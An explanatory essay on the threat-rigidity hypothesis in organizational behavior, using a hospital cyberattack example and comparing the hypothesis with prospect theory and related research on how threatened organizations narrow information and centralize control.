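# Threat rigidity: how organizations centralize decisions and narrow information in a crisis, and what this implies for reliance on AI

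## The threat-rigidity hypothesis as set out in 1981

The threat-rigidity hypothesis holds that when people and organizations expect serious harm, they draw on less information, let fewer people decide, and fall back on what they already know how to do. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed it in 1981 in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior: A Multilevel Analysis*. Martins (2017), in the doctoral dissertation *Threat Rigidity*, quotes their definition of it as a "general tendency for individuals, groups, and organizations to behave rigidly in threatening situations". Management researchers have cited the paper ever since, often to explain why organizations in trouble decide badly. The hypothesis now bears on AI as well, because an institution that wants fewer advisers and faster answers in an emergency might turn to a single AI system, though this is an inference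 from a paper about people.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down the computers at a network of five regional hospitals. Staff cannot open patient records, and nobody knows how long the outage will last. Normally, the chief executive would hear from ward managers, pharmacists, outside consultants and the finance office before making a large decision. Now the chief executive meets with only three deputies and accepts the head of IT's first account of the attack without asking anyone else to check it. Ward managers who used to move staff and cancel appointments on their own authority must phone headquarters first. The hospitals go back to the paper forms they used during a power cut four years earlier.

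The attack is a threat, an event or condition that people expect to harm the vital interests of a person, group or organization. It is also a crisis, meaning a serious threat that is unexpected or uncertain and leaves little time to decide. (A slow fall in patient numbers over ten years would be a threat but not a crisis.) Settling for the first account from the head of IT is restriction of information, which covers using fewer sources, considering fewer alternatives and relying more on prior beliefs. The new rule about phoning headquarters is constriction of control, or centralization, in which influence is concentrated in fewer people, usually higher up. Using the paper forms is the dominant response, the best-learned or most habitual response to that kind of situation.

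### How the model runs

Martins redraws the diagram from the 1981 paper. A change in the environment produces a threat, which has two parallel effects, restriction of information and constriction of control. Both lead to a rigid response, which can then reduce or increase the threat. If the paper forms keep the wards running, the threat shrinks. Otherwise it grows, and the chief executive has another reason to keep the door shut.

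Rigidity here describes the kind of response and has little to do with how busy people are. As Martins remarks, an organization can be frantic and rigid at once, doing more and more of the same thing. The two effects in the middle of the diagram, narrower information and centralized decisions, can also occur separately. A hospital could consult fewer sources while leaving decisions with the wards, or move every decision to headquarters while gathering more reports. Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for the other, although writers often cite the theory as a whole.

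Martins disputes the original parallel arrangement, arguing that people first restrict the information flowing through the organization and then tighten control to enforce the restriction. If so, keeping channels open early in a crisis might prevent some of the centralization. Martins tested a rearranged model on questionnaire answers from 210 foreign-trade professionals in Brazil during that country's financial crisis, and found that it fitted. A good fit shows that the answers vary together as the model requires, but not which change came first, so the original arrangement remains a reasonable default.

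### Three levels and three kinds of evidence

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based their argument on a review of other people's research and ran no experiment of their own. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a detailed summary of the paper for practitioners, describes the research they used at each level.

The evidence on individuals came from stress experiments, largely from the 1940s and 1950s. People under threat rely on prior expectations and take in little new information. They focus on the most prominent cues and neglect peripheral ones. Course notes on the paper, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), add that behavior also changes, with people failing to heed warnings or follow directions. For example, a nurse might keep trying to log in to a dead terminal despite a notice about the outage taped to the wall beside it.

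Experiments are especially useful here because the researcher imposes the threat and can compare people who faced it with people who did not. But these experiments were already old in 1981, and some newer ones disagree with them. In a thesis on decision-making under threat, Laycock found that participants in the threat condition took longer to improve and scored lower through the final trials. Yet they were also less likely to stick with a given choice and more responsive to short-term rewards, which is close to the opposite of rigidity. Another task tested learning when outcomes were volatile or noisy. Using a computational model, Laycock estimated that threat raised participants' learning rate, which is how far a person revises an estimate after each outcome. (At a rate of one half, someone who expected nothing and won ten points would now expect five.) Threat also raised their "inverse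 temperature", which is how consistently a person picks whatever currently looks best.

Laycock reads these results as contrary to threat rigidity, and the faster learning does count against it. The second quantity fits that reading less well, because a person who always picks the current favorite tries few alternatives, and considering fewer alternatives is part of restriction of information. Such tasks may also be a limited test, since a preference acquired minutes earlier in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for a procedure that a hospital has drilled for years. It is fair to conclude that threat does not make individuals rigid in every respect, and that the hypothesis has weaker support at the individual level than the paper's reputation suggests.

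For groups the authors turned to research on cohesion and conformity. Members of a threatened group draw closer to one another, and their ties to other groups weaken. They look for consensus and support the leader. They also ignore solutions that diverge from the emerging view and play down whoever holds out for one, while the dominant members gain influence. Psych Safety's summary makes a good observation here, that these changes arrive together with things that feel like virtues at the time. Nobody in the chief executive's office thinks of the morning as a restriction of information. They think that they are pulling together. (The same symptoms appear in groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's account of how close-knit groups decide badly, and the 1981 authors suspected that outside threat, more than closeness, set it off.)

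The hypothesis draws on studies of crisis and retrenchment for its account of organizations. A threat to an organization usually means scarce resources, stronger competition or a shrinking market, and the course notes list three sets of effects. First, messages overload communication channels, so people simplify what they send and rely on what they already know. Second, control tightens as authority moves up the hierarchy and procedures become more formal. Third, organizations try to save resources by cutting costs and pressing for efficiency.

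The second of these, tighter control, can happen in two ways. Headquarters can make decisions itself, or it can issue a rule that leaves the ward manager nothing to decide. No executive has to be involved when the rule is applied, so a researcher who counted only who signs off on decisions would miss this form of control.

Much of the theory's appeal is that the pattern looks alike at all three levels, but the causes differ. An individual's attention narrows under stress, while an organization's information narrows because, for example, four hundred messages reach an office that can read fifty. These problems need different remedies. The difference in causes also means that laboratory findings about stressed individuals lend little support to claims about firms, which need evidence from firms. Psych Safety's summary similarly describes the parallel between levels as well argued but not demonstrated.

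### When a group splits instead

The account of groups so far holds only if the group blames the threat on something outside itself and expects to overcome it. If members blame the threat on their own failings, or do not think they can overcome it, the prediction reverses. Cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens, members dissent openly and control loosens.

In the hospital example, everyone believes on Monday that foreign criminals broke in and that the systems will be back by Thursday. The board praises the chief executive, and a pharmacist who doubts the plan keeps quiet. By the following week, staff have learned that the IT department ignored a warning about the flaw for months and that the backups do not work. Now the finance director blames the head of IT, two board members want the chief executive gone, and the ward managers have stopped phoning headquarters. The threat is the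 same or worse, but people now blame colleagues instead of outsiders and no longer expect to succeed.

A group should unite, as the theory is famous for predicting, only if it both blames outsiders for the threat and expects to recover. If either condition fails, the group should divide instead. Ma, Ge and Wang (2021), in *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, describe the two outcomes in similar terms and add that a dividing group may gain new information as control loosens. The quarreling board may hear about the broken backups sooner than a united one would have, but it may also be less able to act on the news.

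Later writers often leave this half out. *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), a study of how censorship affected the volunteers who write Chinese Wikipedia, presents the theory as predicting that groups respond to external threats with more centralization and cohesion. The threat in that case did come from outside, so one condition was plausibly met. The other is far less certain, because the volunteers might well have doubted that they could overcome state censorship. If they did, the 1981 model would instead predict looser control and more dissent.

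Ma and colleagues are among those who use the full version. They studied 270 listed Chinese firms in industries that the COVID-19 pandemic had hit hard. They reasoned that few top teams have ever overcome a severe threat, so the worse the threat, the less a team should believe it will succeed and the less it should support its leader. They found that the severity of the threat did alter how the gap in power between a chief executive and the other executives affected the value of the chief executive's breadth of experience for recovery. But their argument depends on whether executives expected to succeed, and nobody asked them. All the data came from a database of company records, and Ma and colleagues inferred the executives' expectations from the size of the shock.

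That gap points to a problem with the theory itself. The first half of the model can explain why a threatened board centralizes, and the second half can explain why it falls apart, so the theory predicts neither outcome unless researchers know beforehand whom the members blame and what they expect. Measuring those two beliefs before observing the board's response would put the theory to a demanding test.

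### When the old response is the right one

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that a rigid response to threat can help or harm an organization, depending on the kind of change it faces. A response that worked last time may be exactly right when change is gradual and the situation still resembles earlier ones, but it makes the threat worse when change is radical and what people learned before no longer applies. According to Psych Safety's summary, they called the effect two-edged because it raises both an organization's chance of surviving and its chance of dying out. "Rigid" is a criticism in everyday speech, and many readers have taken the hypothesis to mean simply that threatened organizations respond badly.

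The hospitals' paper forms, for example, keep the wards running if the attackers have only locked the records, because the outage is then much like the earlier power cut and staff already know the forms. But if the attackers have been altering medication records for a month, the most recent charts that staff can recover and print will contain wrong doses. Staff will carry those charts to the bedside, and because they are practiced at this response, the harm will spread quickly.

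Organizations also have good reasons to tighten up. *Shocking the Crowd* collects several from earlier research: centralization helps a group coordinate when coordination is hard, it draws on existing work practices while resources are low, and greater cohesion reduces time-consuming conflict. A hospital whose five sites each improvised a different paper form on Monday morning would have trouble moving a patient between them by the afternoon. The same study also notes experiments that found no centralization under threat.

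Plotnick and Turoff's review chapter, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, keeps to the original position that learned responses can be effective but are often harmful when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, observe that elsewhere the term took on a pejorative sense its inventors had not intended. They also object that scholars treat the narrowing as something that simply happens to organizations under adversity. On that view, an organization can adjust well only if the threat is fairly small and not very novel. Sutcliffe and Vogus think this underrates organizations, because some have capabilities that counteract rigidity even when the potential losses are large.

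Martins, by contrast, argues that rigidity is entirely counterproductive in a crisis. On this view, crises necessarily differ from earlier threats, because a threat that an organization could safely meet with an old solution would not have been so grave. But this conclusion depends on defining crises as novel, and many grave threats are familiar. A hospital that has lived through six influenza seasons can face a seventh that would kill many patients without a good plan, and the old plan may be the good one. The 1981 distinction concerns a threat's novelty, which is separate from its severity.

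The distinction does not give people inside the organization a way to tell which kind of change they face. The person most likely to notice that the medication records look wrong is a pharmacist or a night nurse, whom nobody is consulting. Restricting information makes it harder for the hospitals to learn that the dominant response no longer fits, just when they are relying on it.

### Admitted limits and later use

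The authors acknowledged that studies throughout their review used overlapping but not equivalent notions of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A threat might be an hour of stressful conditions in an experiment or three years of falling sales at a firm. Control likewise means the influence of dominant members in a small group and the level at which managers make decisions in a large company. According to Martins, the authors also warned readers to expect ambiguity and some drift from the original definition as people applied the idea.

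More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard*, for the *Journal of Management*. They found that the theory was popular and that researchers had applied it in many fields, but without keeping closely to its assumptions and core arguments or doing much to develop it. Amabile and Conti (1999), for example, used it to explain how downsizing changes a workplace and its conditions for creativity. Pahng and Kang (2023), in *Voice vs. silence*, used it to explain why employees under stress keep quiet, and contrasted it with prospect theory, which predicts that people facing losses take more risks. Neither use is unreasonable, but both rely heavily on a model that its authors had called speculative.

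Martins had earlier tried to measure the same looseness. He found that the 1981 paper was the second most cited work in research on organizational decline, cited by about a fifth of all papers in the field, but that few studies had tested it and their results were mixed. A search for "threat rigidity" in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, returned 179 papers, and no author had written more than three of them. Martins also ran the abstracts through software that groups words by how often they occur together. The terms for threat and rigidity formed a group apart from the rest, which Martins took as a sign that authors mention the theory as a possible explanation without developing it further. The shortage of tests is stronger evidence of looseness than the word patterns, which reveal little about how a paper uses an idea and might have other causes.

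DeBode and colleagues ask future researchers for a clearer account of which threats produce rigid responses, more work on the conditions under which the theory holds, and better methods for following rigidity and its results across levels and over time. The 1981 paper had already begun on the second request by making its predictions depend on blame and expected success, and by distinguishing gradual from radical change. The third would directly test the parallel between individuals, groups and organizations. Both depend on the first, because a researcher who counts a bad quarter as a threat and one who counts only a looming bankruptcy can reach opposite findings about rigidity even if they agree on how organizations respond to each.

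## What counts as a threat, and why rival theories predict risk-taking

A looming bankruptcy plainly endangers a firm's vital interests, but a bad quarter may not. Researchers can rarely observe a threat directly, so they usually record something close to it, such as falling profits, a tight deadline or an unpredictable market. Each of these can occur without a threat and might still narrow attention or tighten control.

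Uncertainty is especially easy to confuse with threat. If the hospital network is waiting to hear about a research grant, the outcome is uncertain, but a refusal would leave every ward running as before. If a regulator has announced that it will close one site in March, the staff there face a threat with little uncertainty. Researchers have varied the two separately in an experiment on small groups, but in real crises they usually occur together.

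Time pressure raises a similar problem. Suppose a supplier offers the hospitals half-price scanners until five o'clock. The chief executive might consult only three people and skip the usual review, even though the worst outcome is paying full price later. By definition, a crisis combines a threat with a short deadline, so a researcher who finds narrow consultation in a crisis cannot tell from that alone whether the threat or the deadline caused it.

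Poor performance means a result below some target. A hospital network that planned for a 5% surplus and earned 3% has performed poorly but is in no danger. A firm with excellent accounts, however, may face a serious threat. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov studied firms that stood to lose knowledge. They used a quasi-natural experiment, in which an outside event rather than the researcher exposes some firms to the threat, and found that the threat could make firms' research and development less dynamic.

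Threats and opportunities both seem urgent and difficult, and both tend to prompt action, according to George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. The same event can also be either one, depending on who is looking at it. Brockner and James (2008), in *Toward an understanding of when executives see crisis as opportunity*, set out factors that lead executives to see a crisis as an opportunity. *Threat, Kinds and Effects of*, a chapter on conflict between groups, notes that psychologists emphasize how subjective threat is. A researcher may therefore code a fall in profits as a threat when the managers saw it as an opportunity to drop an old product.

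### Expected loss and lack of control

In 1987 Jane Dutton, who had co-written the 1981 paper, and Susan Jackson described a threat as a negative situation in which loss is likely and people have relatively little control. An opportunity is a positive situation in which gain is likely and people have relatively high control. Later definitions are similar. Managing Research Library's *threat perception* gives a version from Gilbert (2005) that adds a deep sense of vulnerability.

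George and colleagues report, however, that researchers who measured how managers interpret events found two features, not three. Managers distinguished the loss or gain of resources from the loss or gain of control, but they did not judge "negative" separately. The two features were only moderately correlated, at 0.50 to 0.56, so either one accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in the other, and managers evidently often see one without the other.

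A threat can involve a loss of resources, a loss of control, or both. If the hospital network must cut a known sum from next year's budget and can choose where, it expects a loss but keeps a good deal of control. If a ministry guarantees the budget but takes over all staffing decisions, the network keeps its money and loses control. The cyberattack threatens both. "Expected harm to vital interests" is a fair description of a threat, but it does not specify which of these situations people think they are in.

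How long a loss of control lasts also matters. Psychologists generally accept that a prolonged loss of control saps people's energy and will to act, but Greenaway (2015) notes that short-term reactions are quite different. Managers could therefore behave differently in a two-day outage than in a two-year decline, even if they felt equally powerless in both.

### Why a loss might make people bolder

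Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position. Losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone facing a loss therefore tends to prefer a gamble that might erase it.

Suppose a firm is being sued. It can settle for 10 million, or go to trial with an even chance of paying 20 million or nothing. The average cost is 10 million either way, so a firm that was indifferent to risk would have no preference. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published estimates that allow a calculation: raise the size of the loss to the power 0.88, then multiply by −2.25. With sums in millions, settling has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. Losing 20 million has a value of about −31.4, and an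 even chance of it is worth half that, about −15.7. Going to trial is the less painful choice, so the firm gambles. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

The 2.25 is the extra weight given to losses over gains, and it doesn't affect the choice here because it multiplies both options. The firm prefers court because the exponent is below 1, which makes losing 20 million feel less than twice as bad as losing 10 million. The preference is slight. By the same formula, the firm would accept any settlement below about 9.1 million, a discount of roughly a tenth.

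The behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, makes a similar prediction. In this theory, managers compare performance with an aspiration level based on the firm's own past or on similar firms. When results fall short, they search for a solution and accept more risk than they would if results were good. Prospect theory normally uses the status quo as its reference point instead of an aspiration level.

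Firms also adjust their aspirations over time. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) estimated how quickly Japanese shipbuilders did this. For return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' investment), the best-fitting formula gave a weight of one tenth to the old aspiration and nine tenths to recent performance. With those weights, a firm that aimed for 8% and earned 2% would aim for only 2.6% the next year. A return of 3% would then count as a success, although it would have been a failure the year before.

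These theories differ from threat rigidity in what they predict about information as well as risk. According to George and colleagues, Kahneman suggested that people facing a possible loss process information and search for solutions faster, which makes them more likely to consider unfamiliar options. Threat rigidity predicts that people will use fewer sources, consider fewer alternatives and return to habit.

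Threat rigidity predicts a return to habit, which people often shorten to "caution", but a habit can be risky. If a firm's lawyers have taken every claim to trial for twenty years, trial is their dominant response and settling would be the novel choice. Threat rigidity and prospect theory would then both predict a trial. A researcher who counted trials as risk-taking would wrongly record this habit as evidence against rigidity. Most research comparing these theories measures risk, so it tests threat rigidity only where the risky option is also unfamiliar.

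### When losing would close the firm

Now suppose that paying 20 million would close the firm. The owners would lose the 20 million and also whatever the business would have earned later. The preference for trial was slight, so the same formula favors settling if closure costs the owners more than about 22 million in total.

March and Zur Shapira gave a different explanation for such reversals. In their model, managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and a survival point, the level of performance at which the organization fails. When performance falls short, managers who focus on the aspiration level may take a risk to close the gap, while those who focus on the survival point see the shortfall as another step toward failure and avoid risk. In the lawsuit, a manager concerned with survival would settle, because settling carries no chance of closure and a trial carries an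 even chance. But this caution depends on having a safe option. If paying 10 million would also close the firm, the same manager would go to trial, because that would be the firm's only chance of surviving.

Some managers that March and Shapira interviewed held both views. They agreed that missing a target justifies taking more risk, but they also thought risk was more acceptable when the firm had enough assets for them to feel in control of its future.

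Audia and Greve used this to predict how firm size affects risk-taking. A large firm can survive many bad years, so its managers should focus on the aspiration level, while a small firm's managers should focus on the survival point because it is close. Poor results should therefore make large firms take more risk and small firms take less.

They had good reason to look for a factor that would divide firms this way, because earlier findings conflicted. They found only six studies that showed how performance below the aspiration level affected risk-taking by firms. Four pointed to more risk-taking and two to less, although those two had predicted more.

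Their own study covered 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995, totaling 178 firm-years (one firm in one year). They measured risk by factory expansion, especially investment in machinery. Shipyard equipment is specialized and hard to move, demand for ships fluctuates widely, and the firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment, so a mistaken expansion was hard to undo. Mitsubishi, the largest firm, had 78,104 employees at its peak, and Naikai, the smallest, had as few as 538.

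When Audia and Greve analyzed all the firms together, return on equity below the aspiration level had no clear effect on machinery, because the effects for small and large firms were opposite. The estimates imply that when return on equity was ten percentage points below the aspiration level, the smallest firms ended the year with about 7% less machinery than if they had met that level, and the largest with about 31% more. The pattern was the same for return on assets (profit as a share of everything the firm owns).

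The results for overall expansion, which also counted other property and workers, were similar but weaker. Small firms again held back after poor results. Large firms expanded more when their return on equity fell short, but showed no reliable response to a shortfall in return on assets. Comparisons with other shipbuilders had no reliable effect in any model that allowed for size, so managers seem to have judged their firms against the firms' own past performance.

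A shortage of cash could have produced the same pattern, since a small firm may be unable to afford a new crane after a bad year. Audia and Greve adjusted for operating cash flow and still found the difference. They also found that expansion was more dangerous for small firms. It increased their debts and the share of their cash that went on interest, but had neither effect on large firms.

This is the most careful attempt at reconciliation, but it covers only 11 firms. The larger firms were also much more diversified (correlation 0.77), so other lines of business may have protected them as much as size did. The study leaves out another 12 builders of large and medium-sized ships, two of which failed during the period, because they were unlisted and Audia and Greve could not obtain their accounts. Even the smallest firm in the study would count as medium-sized or large in many industries.

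The theory also does not define "small" in advance. If we interpolate between the largest and smallest firms, the response to a shortfall in return on equity changes direction at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery and 6,600 for overall expansion. A shipbuilder with 4,000 employees would therefore be expected to respond boldly on one measure and cautiously on the other.

The study also has no data on whether managers were thinking about survival, how many sources they used or who made the decisions. It does provide good evidence that firms with less to fall back on take fewer risks after poor results. Managers may have avoided risk because they considered less information, as threat rigidity suggests, or because they had considered every option and sensibly wanted to avoid bankruptcy.

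### Known and unknown odds

Another way to reconcile the theories is to assign each to a different kind of threat. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, distinguished the loss of tangible resources, which matters to prospect theory, from the loss of control, which matters to threat rigidity. They compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with one in which the organization's characteristics alter its response. Threats had the predicted effects in both models, but opportunities did not.

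*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025), a study of Scandinavian managers, found that threats to control led to more internally directed actions, such as cutting costs or reorganizing a department instead of entering a new market. This fits threat rigidity reasonably well, since an organization usually has more control over its own departments than over its customers. But an internal action can also be new and risky. A hospital that replaced its entire records system after the cyberattack would be acting internally and breaking with habit.

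William Ocasio made a related distinction in 1995 between risks with known and unknown odds. George and colleagues quote him as saying that prospect theory deals with "objectively risky but well-specified alternatives", whereas threat rigidity concerns choices whose odds nobody knows. In the lawsuit, an even chance of losing is a known risk, so prospect theory should apply. If the claim rested on a new law that no court had interpreted, the lawyers could not honestly give any odds, and threat rigidity should apply instead.

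This distinction is sensible, but it differs from the one between loss and control. A roulette player, for example, knows the odds exactly but has no control over the outcome. George and colleagues connect the two distinctions by arguing that an environment with unpredictable outcomes feels uncontrollable, which may often be true. But their argument brings uncertainty back into the meaning of threat, so a researcher who wants to know which of the two causes rigidity has to separate them again.

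Ocasio's work also suggests that change and rigidity can occur together. Ocasio presented an earlier working paper, *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*, as a reconciliation of the two theories. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* summarizes Ocasio as arguing that adversity starts change, but that the organization's past experience, culture and information systems, along with other organizations' solutions, shape it. In *Failure-Induced Change and Threat-Rigidity Under Economic Adversity*, a 1993 paper on whether firms choose new chief executives from inside or outside, Ocasio describes how a program that an organization has adopted before stays in its memory as a script, a sequence of actions linked to a particular kind of event.

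A board that hired an outsider the last time profits collapsed may well do so again. The staff will see an upheaval, yet the board will have followed its usual script. *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis*, a 2018 review, calls the combination a paradox, but much of the puzzle disappears once one asks what changed and what stayed the same. (Gilbert's study of newspapers makes use of a similar difference, between where a firm spends its money and how its people work.)

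George and colleagues extended the reconciliation to predict when organizations break with convention. They predicted that organizations will try unconventional responses when they expect to lose resources, and conventional ones when they expect to lose control. They cite a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it might lose funding, and activist organizations that adopted the structures their constituents expected in order to keep control. The predictions reverse for opportunities, even though the 2001 study had not found the expected effects there. The examples fit the argument, but George and colleagues did not test it.

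### Whether the reconciled theory could fail a test

*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* appears to directly test threat rigidity against prospect theory. Of 385 Scandinavian managers who received the survey, 134 took part and 95 gave usable answers. The managers read scenarios involving gains and losses and chose how many changes to make to their firm's business model, such as altering prices or seeking customers abroad. They chose an average of 4.76 changes when facing gains and 3.45 when facing losses. The study presents this as support for threat rigidity and against prospect theory.

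The scenarios make that conclusion doubtful. In the least risky one, doing nothing brought a certain gain of 50 units, while making changes brought an expected gain of 80. In the riskiest, doing nothing brought a certain loss of 50, while making changes brought an expected loss of 125. A manager who compared the expected outcomes would make changes in the first case and do nothing in the second, even without feeling threatened. The result also conflicts with the 2017 study by Saebi and colleagues on which the experiment was modeled. That study used a survey of Norwegian firms after the financial crisis and found more change among firms facing threats than among those facing opportunities.

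Ocasio's distinction also places a scenario with stated amounts of money under prospect theory, so managers should have been bolder when facing losses. The distinction may be wrong, or the managers may have felt a loss of control that the scenario did not mention, or they may have been thinking about survival. We cannot rule out these explanations without a measure of what the managers felt.

De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, thinks this difficulty is permanent. Both theories depend on things researchers cannot observe, such as hidden conflicts for the behavioral theory and restricted information for threat rigidity, so no single "litmus test" will ever rule out either one. De Schryver criticizes Shimizu's 2007 study, which used the behavioral theory to explain responses to small losses and threat rigidity to explain responses to large ones.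 Shimizu found that US firms sold off more of their businesses as performance fell, but that the effect tapered off, as this division would predict. De Schryver objects that the 1981 paper on threat rigidity applied to anything that feels threatening, including a missed target at a firm in no danger of closing.

De Schryver also doubts that prospect theory describes most managers' decisions. Managers rarely face a gamble with stated odds and an immediate deadline. They can usually wait, learn more and persuade colleagues before committing money. Those colleagues may disagree about whether there is a loss. If one director hoped for a return of 8% and another for 4%, a return of 6% gives the first a reason to take risks and the second a reason to leave things alone. The firm's response depends on how the two settle their disagreement, which no theory of a single decision-maker can explain.

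De Schryver is right about the practice of much of this research but too pessimistic about what is possible. If researchers decide after the event whether managers were watching a target or the survival point, whether they felt a loss of money or of control, and whether they knew the odds, the reconciled theory fits any outcome. George and colleagues make this worse by proposing that managers who are unsure what kind of threat they face will take some actions that fit one theory and some that fit the other. But Audia and Greve chose firm size as their dividing line and tested a prediction that could fail, and it did fail for large firms' overall expansion, measured by return on assets.

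The theories also differ over how organizations make decisions, and some of this difference can be observed. De Schryver suggests watching what people do and say, because the behavioral theory expects them to reach a consensus, while threat rigidity expects one person to dominate. Suppose two firms facing the same lawsuit both go to trial. The first firm's chief executive decided alone after one call to the usual law firm, while the second firm's directors compared three legal opinions and argued for a week. A study of risk-taking would record the same result for both, although only the first firm had restricted its information and constricted control.

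## How threat narrows the information an organization uses

The chief executive who called one law firm and then went to trial narrowed the company's information in two ways, by using a single source and considering a single alternative. The two often occur together, but a board could also hear from ten advisers who all recommend a trial, or from one lawyer who sets out four options. Information also narrows when people give more weight to what they already believe, and when messages arrive faster than people can read them, so they drop some and simplify the rest.

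All of this could happen in the hospital network without stress narrowing anyone's attention. The chief executive loses sources of information when the discussion moves to a small room, because the people outside it have no occasion to speak, and when people hold back bad news. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, traced part of Nokia's fall between 2005 and 2010 to shared fear among its top and middle managers. Middle managers who feared their superiors passed on less bad news, so top managers overestimated the company's technology, as even calm executives would have done with the same reports.

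An organization under threat considers fewer alternatives because working one out usually takes a department. If nobody from the finance office or the ambulance service is at the meeting, nobody calculates what it would cost to send patients elsewhere, and the option never comes up. The organization also relies more on its prior beliefs because it has written them down. Suppose the hospitals' emergency plan assumes that an outage lasts one day. People pass along a report that fits the plan without question, but somebody has to argue for a report that contradicts it.

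In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the theory on 24 groups playing Tycoon, a game about managing a simulated company. Groups processed less information under threat, as the 1981 paper predicted, but they did not centralize control. This is good evidence that the two effects can occur separately. However, "less information processing" could cover several kinds of narrowing, and the remedy depends on which kind occurred.

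### Overloaded channels

Overload narrows information even when nobody is afraid. When headquarters receives more messages than it can read, somebody has to choose among them or have an AI system summarize them all. If the AI system summarizes them, the whole office depends on one channel. Ward managers also learn to send two lines instead of a page, so a query about three odd doses becomes "minor charting issues."

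*Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how overload and error can reinforce each other. Headquarters receives orders from above and requests for decisions from the field, and answers each with a command. As the load rises, a larger share of the commands is wrong. Wrong commands cause problems in the field, which sends back more requests. If headquarters issues x commands and a fraction f(x) of them is wrong, the field returns K × x × f(x) new requests, where K is the number of requests each wrong command generates. The error curve f is S-shaped, so errors are rare at low loads, climb steeply in the middle and level off near 100%.

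Suppose headquarters would get about 2% of its decisions wrong at 60 a day and half of them wrong at 100, and that each wrong decision produces two new requests. With 60 fresh requests a day, the model settles at about 63 decisions a day, about 2% of them wrong. With 65 fresh requests, the number of decisions never settles. It rises slowly through the seventies, passes 100, and soon most decisions are wrong. If ward managers could repair most errors themselves, so that each wrong decision produced only half a new request, headquarters could easily handle 65 fresh requests a day.

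The rule that ward managers must phone headquarters therefore adds to the load and stops the people who could have absorbed the errors from doing so. Hubbard and colleagues recommend giving lower levels more authority, or letting them act unless headquarters objects. In their larger simulated hierarchies, overload in one office spread to its superiors and then to the offices below those superiors.

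These are simulations, with no data from a real organization. Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that the S-shaped curve comes from experiments on simple tasks and that there is little evidence of it in teams. The model also does not require a threat, so a hospital that opened a very popular clinic could overload its headquarters in the same way.

### Messages at a hedge fund

Researchers can rarely count an organization's sources of information, but a hedge fund gave Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg all its instant messages from 2010 and 2011, about 22 million, for *Social Networks Under Stress* (2016). The messages connected 8,646 people, of whom only 184 worked for the fund. For each stock on each day, the researchers mapped who discussed it with whom, and examined how the map changed when the price moved.

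On days with large price moves, a trader's contacts were more likely to talk to one another. Traders relied more on strong ties, meaning the people they had already messaged most, and a smaller share of their conversations was with outsiders. Romero and colleagues say the network "turtled up." They defined a shock as a price move of more than 5% after three quieter days. They found that most features of the network returned to normal a day or two after a shock.

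The shift was small, as the estimates imply that a 10% price move reduced outsiders' share of conversations by at most about one percentage point. More employees also joined in. Suppose the fund had 100 conversations about a stock on a quiet day, 30 of them with outsiders, and 150 on a busy day, 44 of them with outsiders. The outside share would fall from 30% to about 29%, but the fund would have 14 more outside conversations. So during a shock, the fund probably heard from more outside sources, even though outsiders' share of its conversations fell slightly.

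It is also hard to attribute the change to threat, because the network turned inward about as much when prices rose as when they fell. The traders did use more words for anger, anxiety and sadness when prices fell, and more positive words when they rose. But a hedge fund can profit from a falling price by selling short (selling borrowed shares and buying them back later for less), so it could gain from a move in either direction. Although Romero and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which price changes put traders under physical stress, surprise and urgency would explain the pattern equally well, since people who need a fast answer tend to ask someone familiar.

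The shape of the network predicted whether a trade was well timed, and did so better than price changes did. But Romero and colleagues left open whether turning inward helped or hurt the fund's performance more generally.

D'Aveni and MacMillan (1990), in *Crisis and the Content of Managerial Communications*, studied attention over a longer period by comparing top managers' letters to shareholders at failing and surviving firms. In a crisis, the survivors' managers wrote more about the world outside the firm, while the failing firms' managers concentrated on internal matters and neglected customers and demand. This fits the idea that narrowing is dangerous. But managers also write these letters to persuade shareholders, so a manager who knows that customers are leaving may prefer not to mention it. The survivors are also a problem for threat rigidity theory, because their managers looked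 outward in a crisis.

### People who ask more colleagues

Some people respond to a possible loss by consulting more widely. *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations* (Srivastava, 2015) describes an experiment in which 158 leaders at a health care company listened to a voicemail from an actor playing their chief executive, who announced a major change. They then read that they stood to gain or lose from the change, and that they had either more or less control over the outcome. When asked to list the colleagues with whom they would discuss it, those facing a loss named about 4.7 and those facing a gain about 3.6. In a second experiment, with 129 employees of various organizations, those facing a loss named 3.4 colleagues and those facing a gain 2.4.

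These results count against any simple claim that threatened people use fewer sources. But the threat was to the participants' own jobs and standing, and an employee may call five colleagues for sympathy or political support without learning anything about the organization's problem. Srivastava also compared a possible loss with a possible gain, not with ordinary conditions, and could not check whether people would actually contact those they named.

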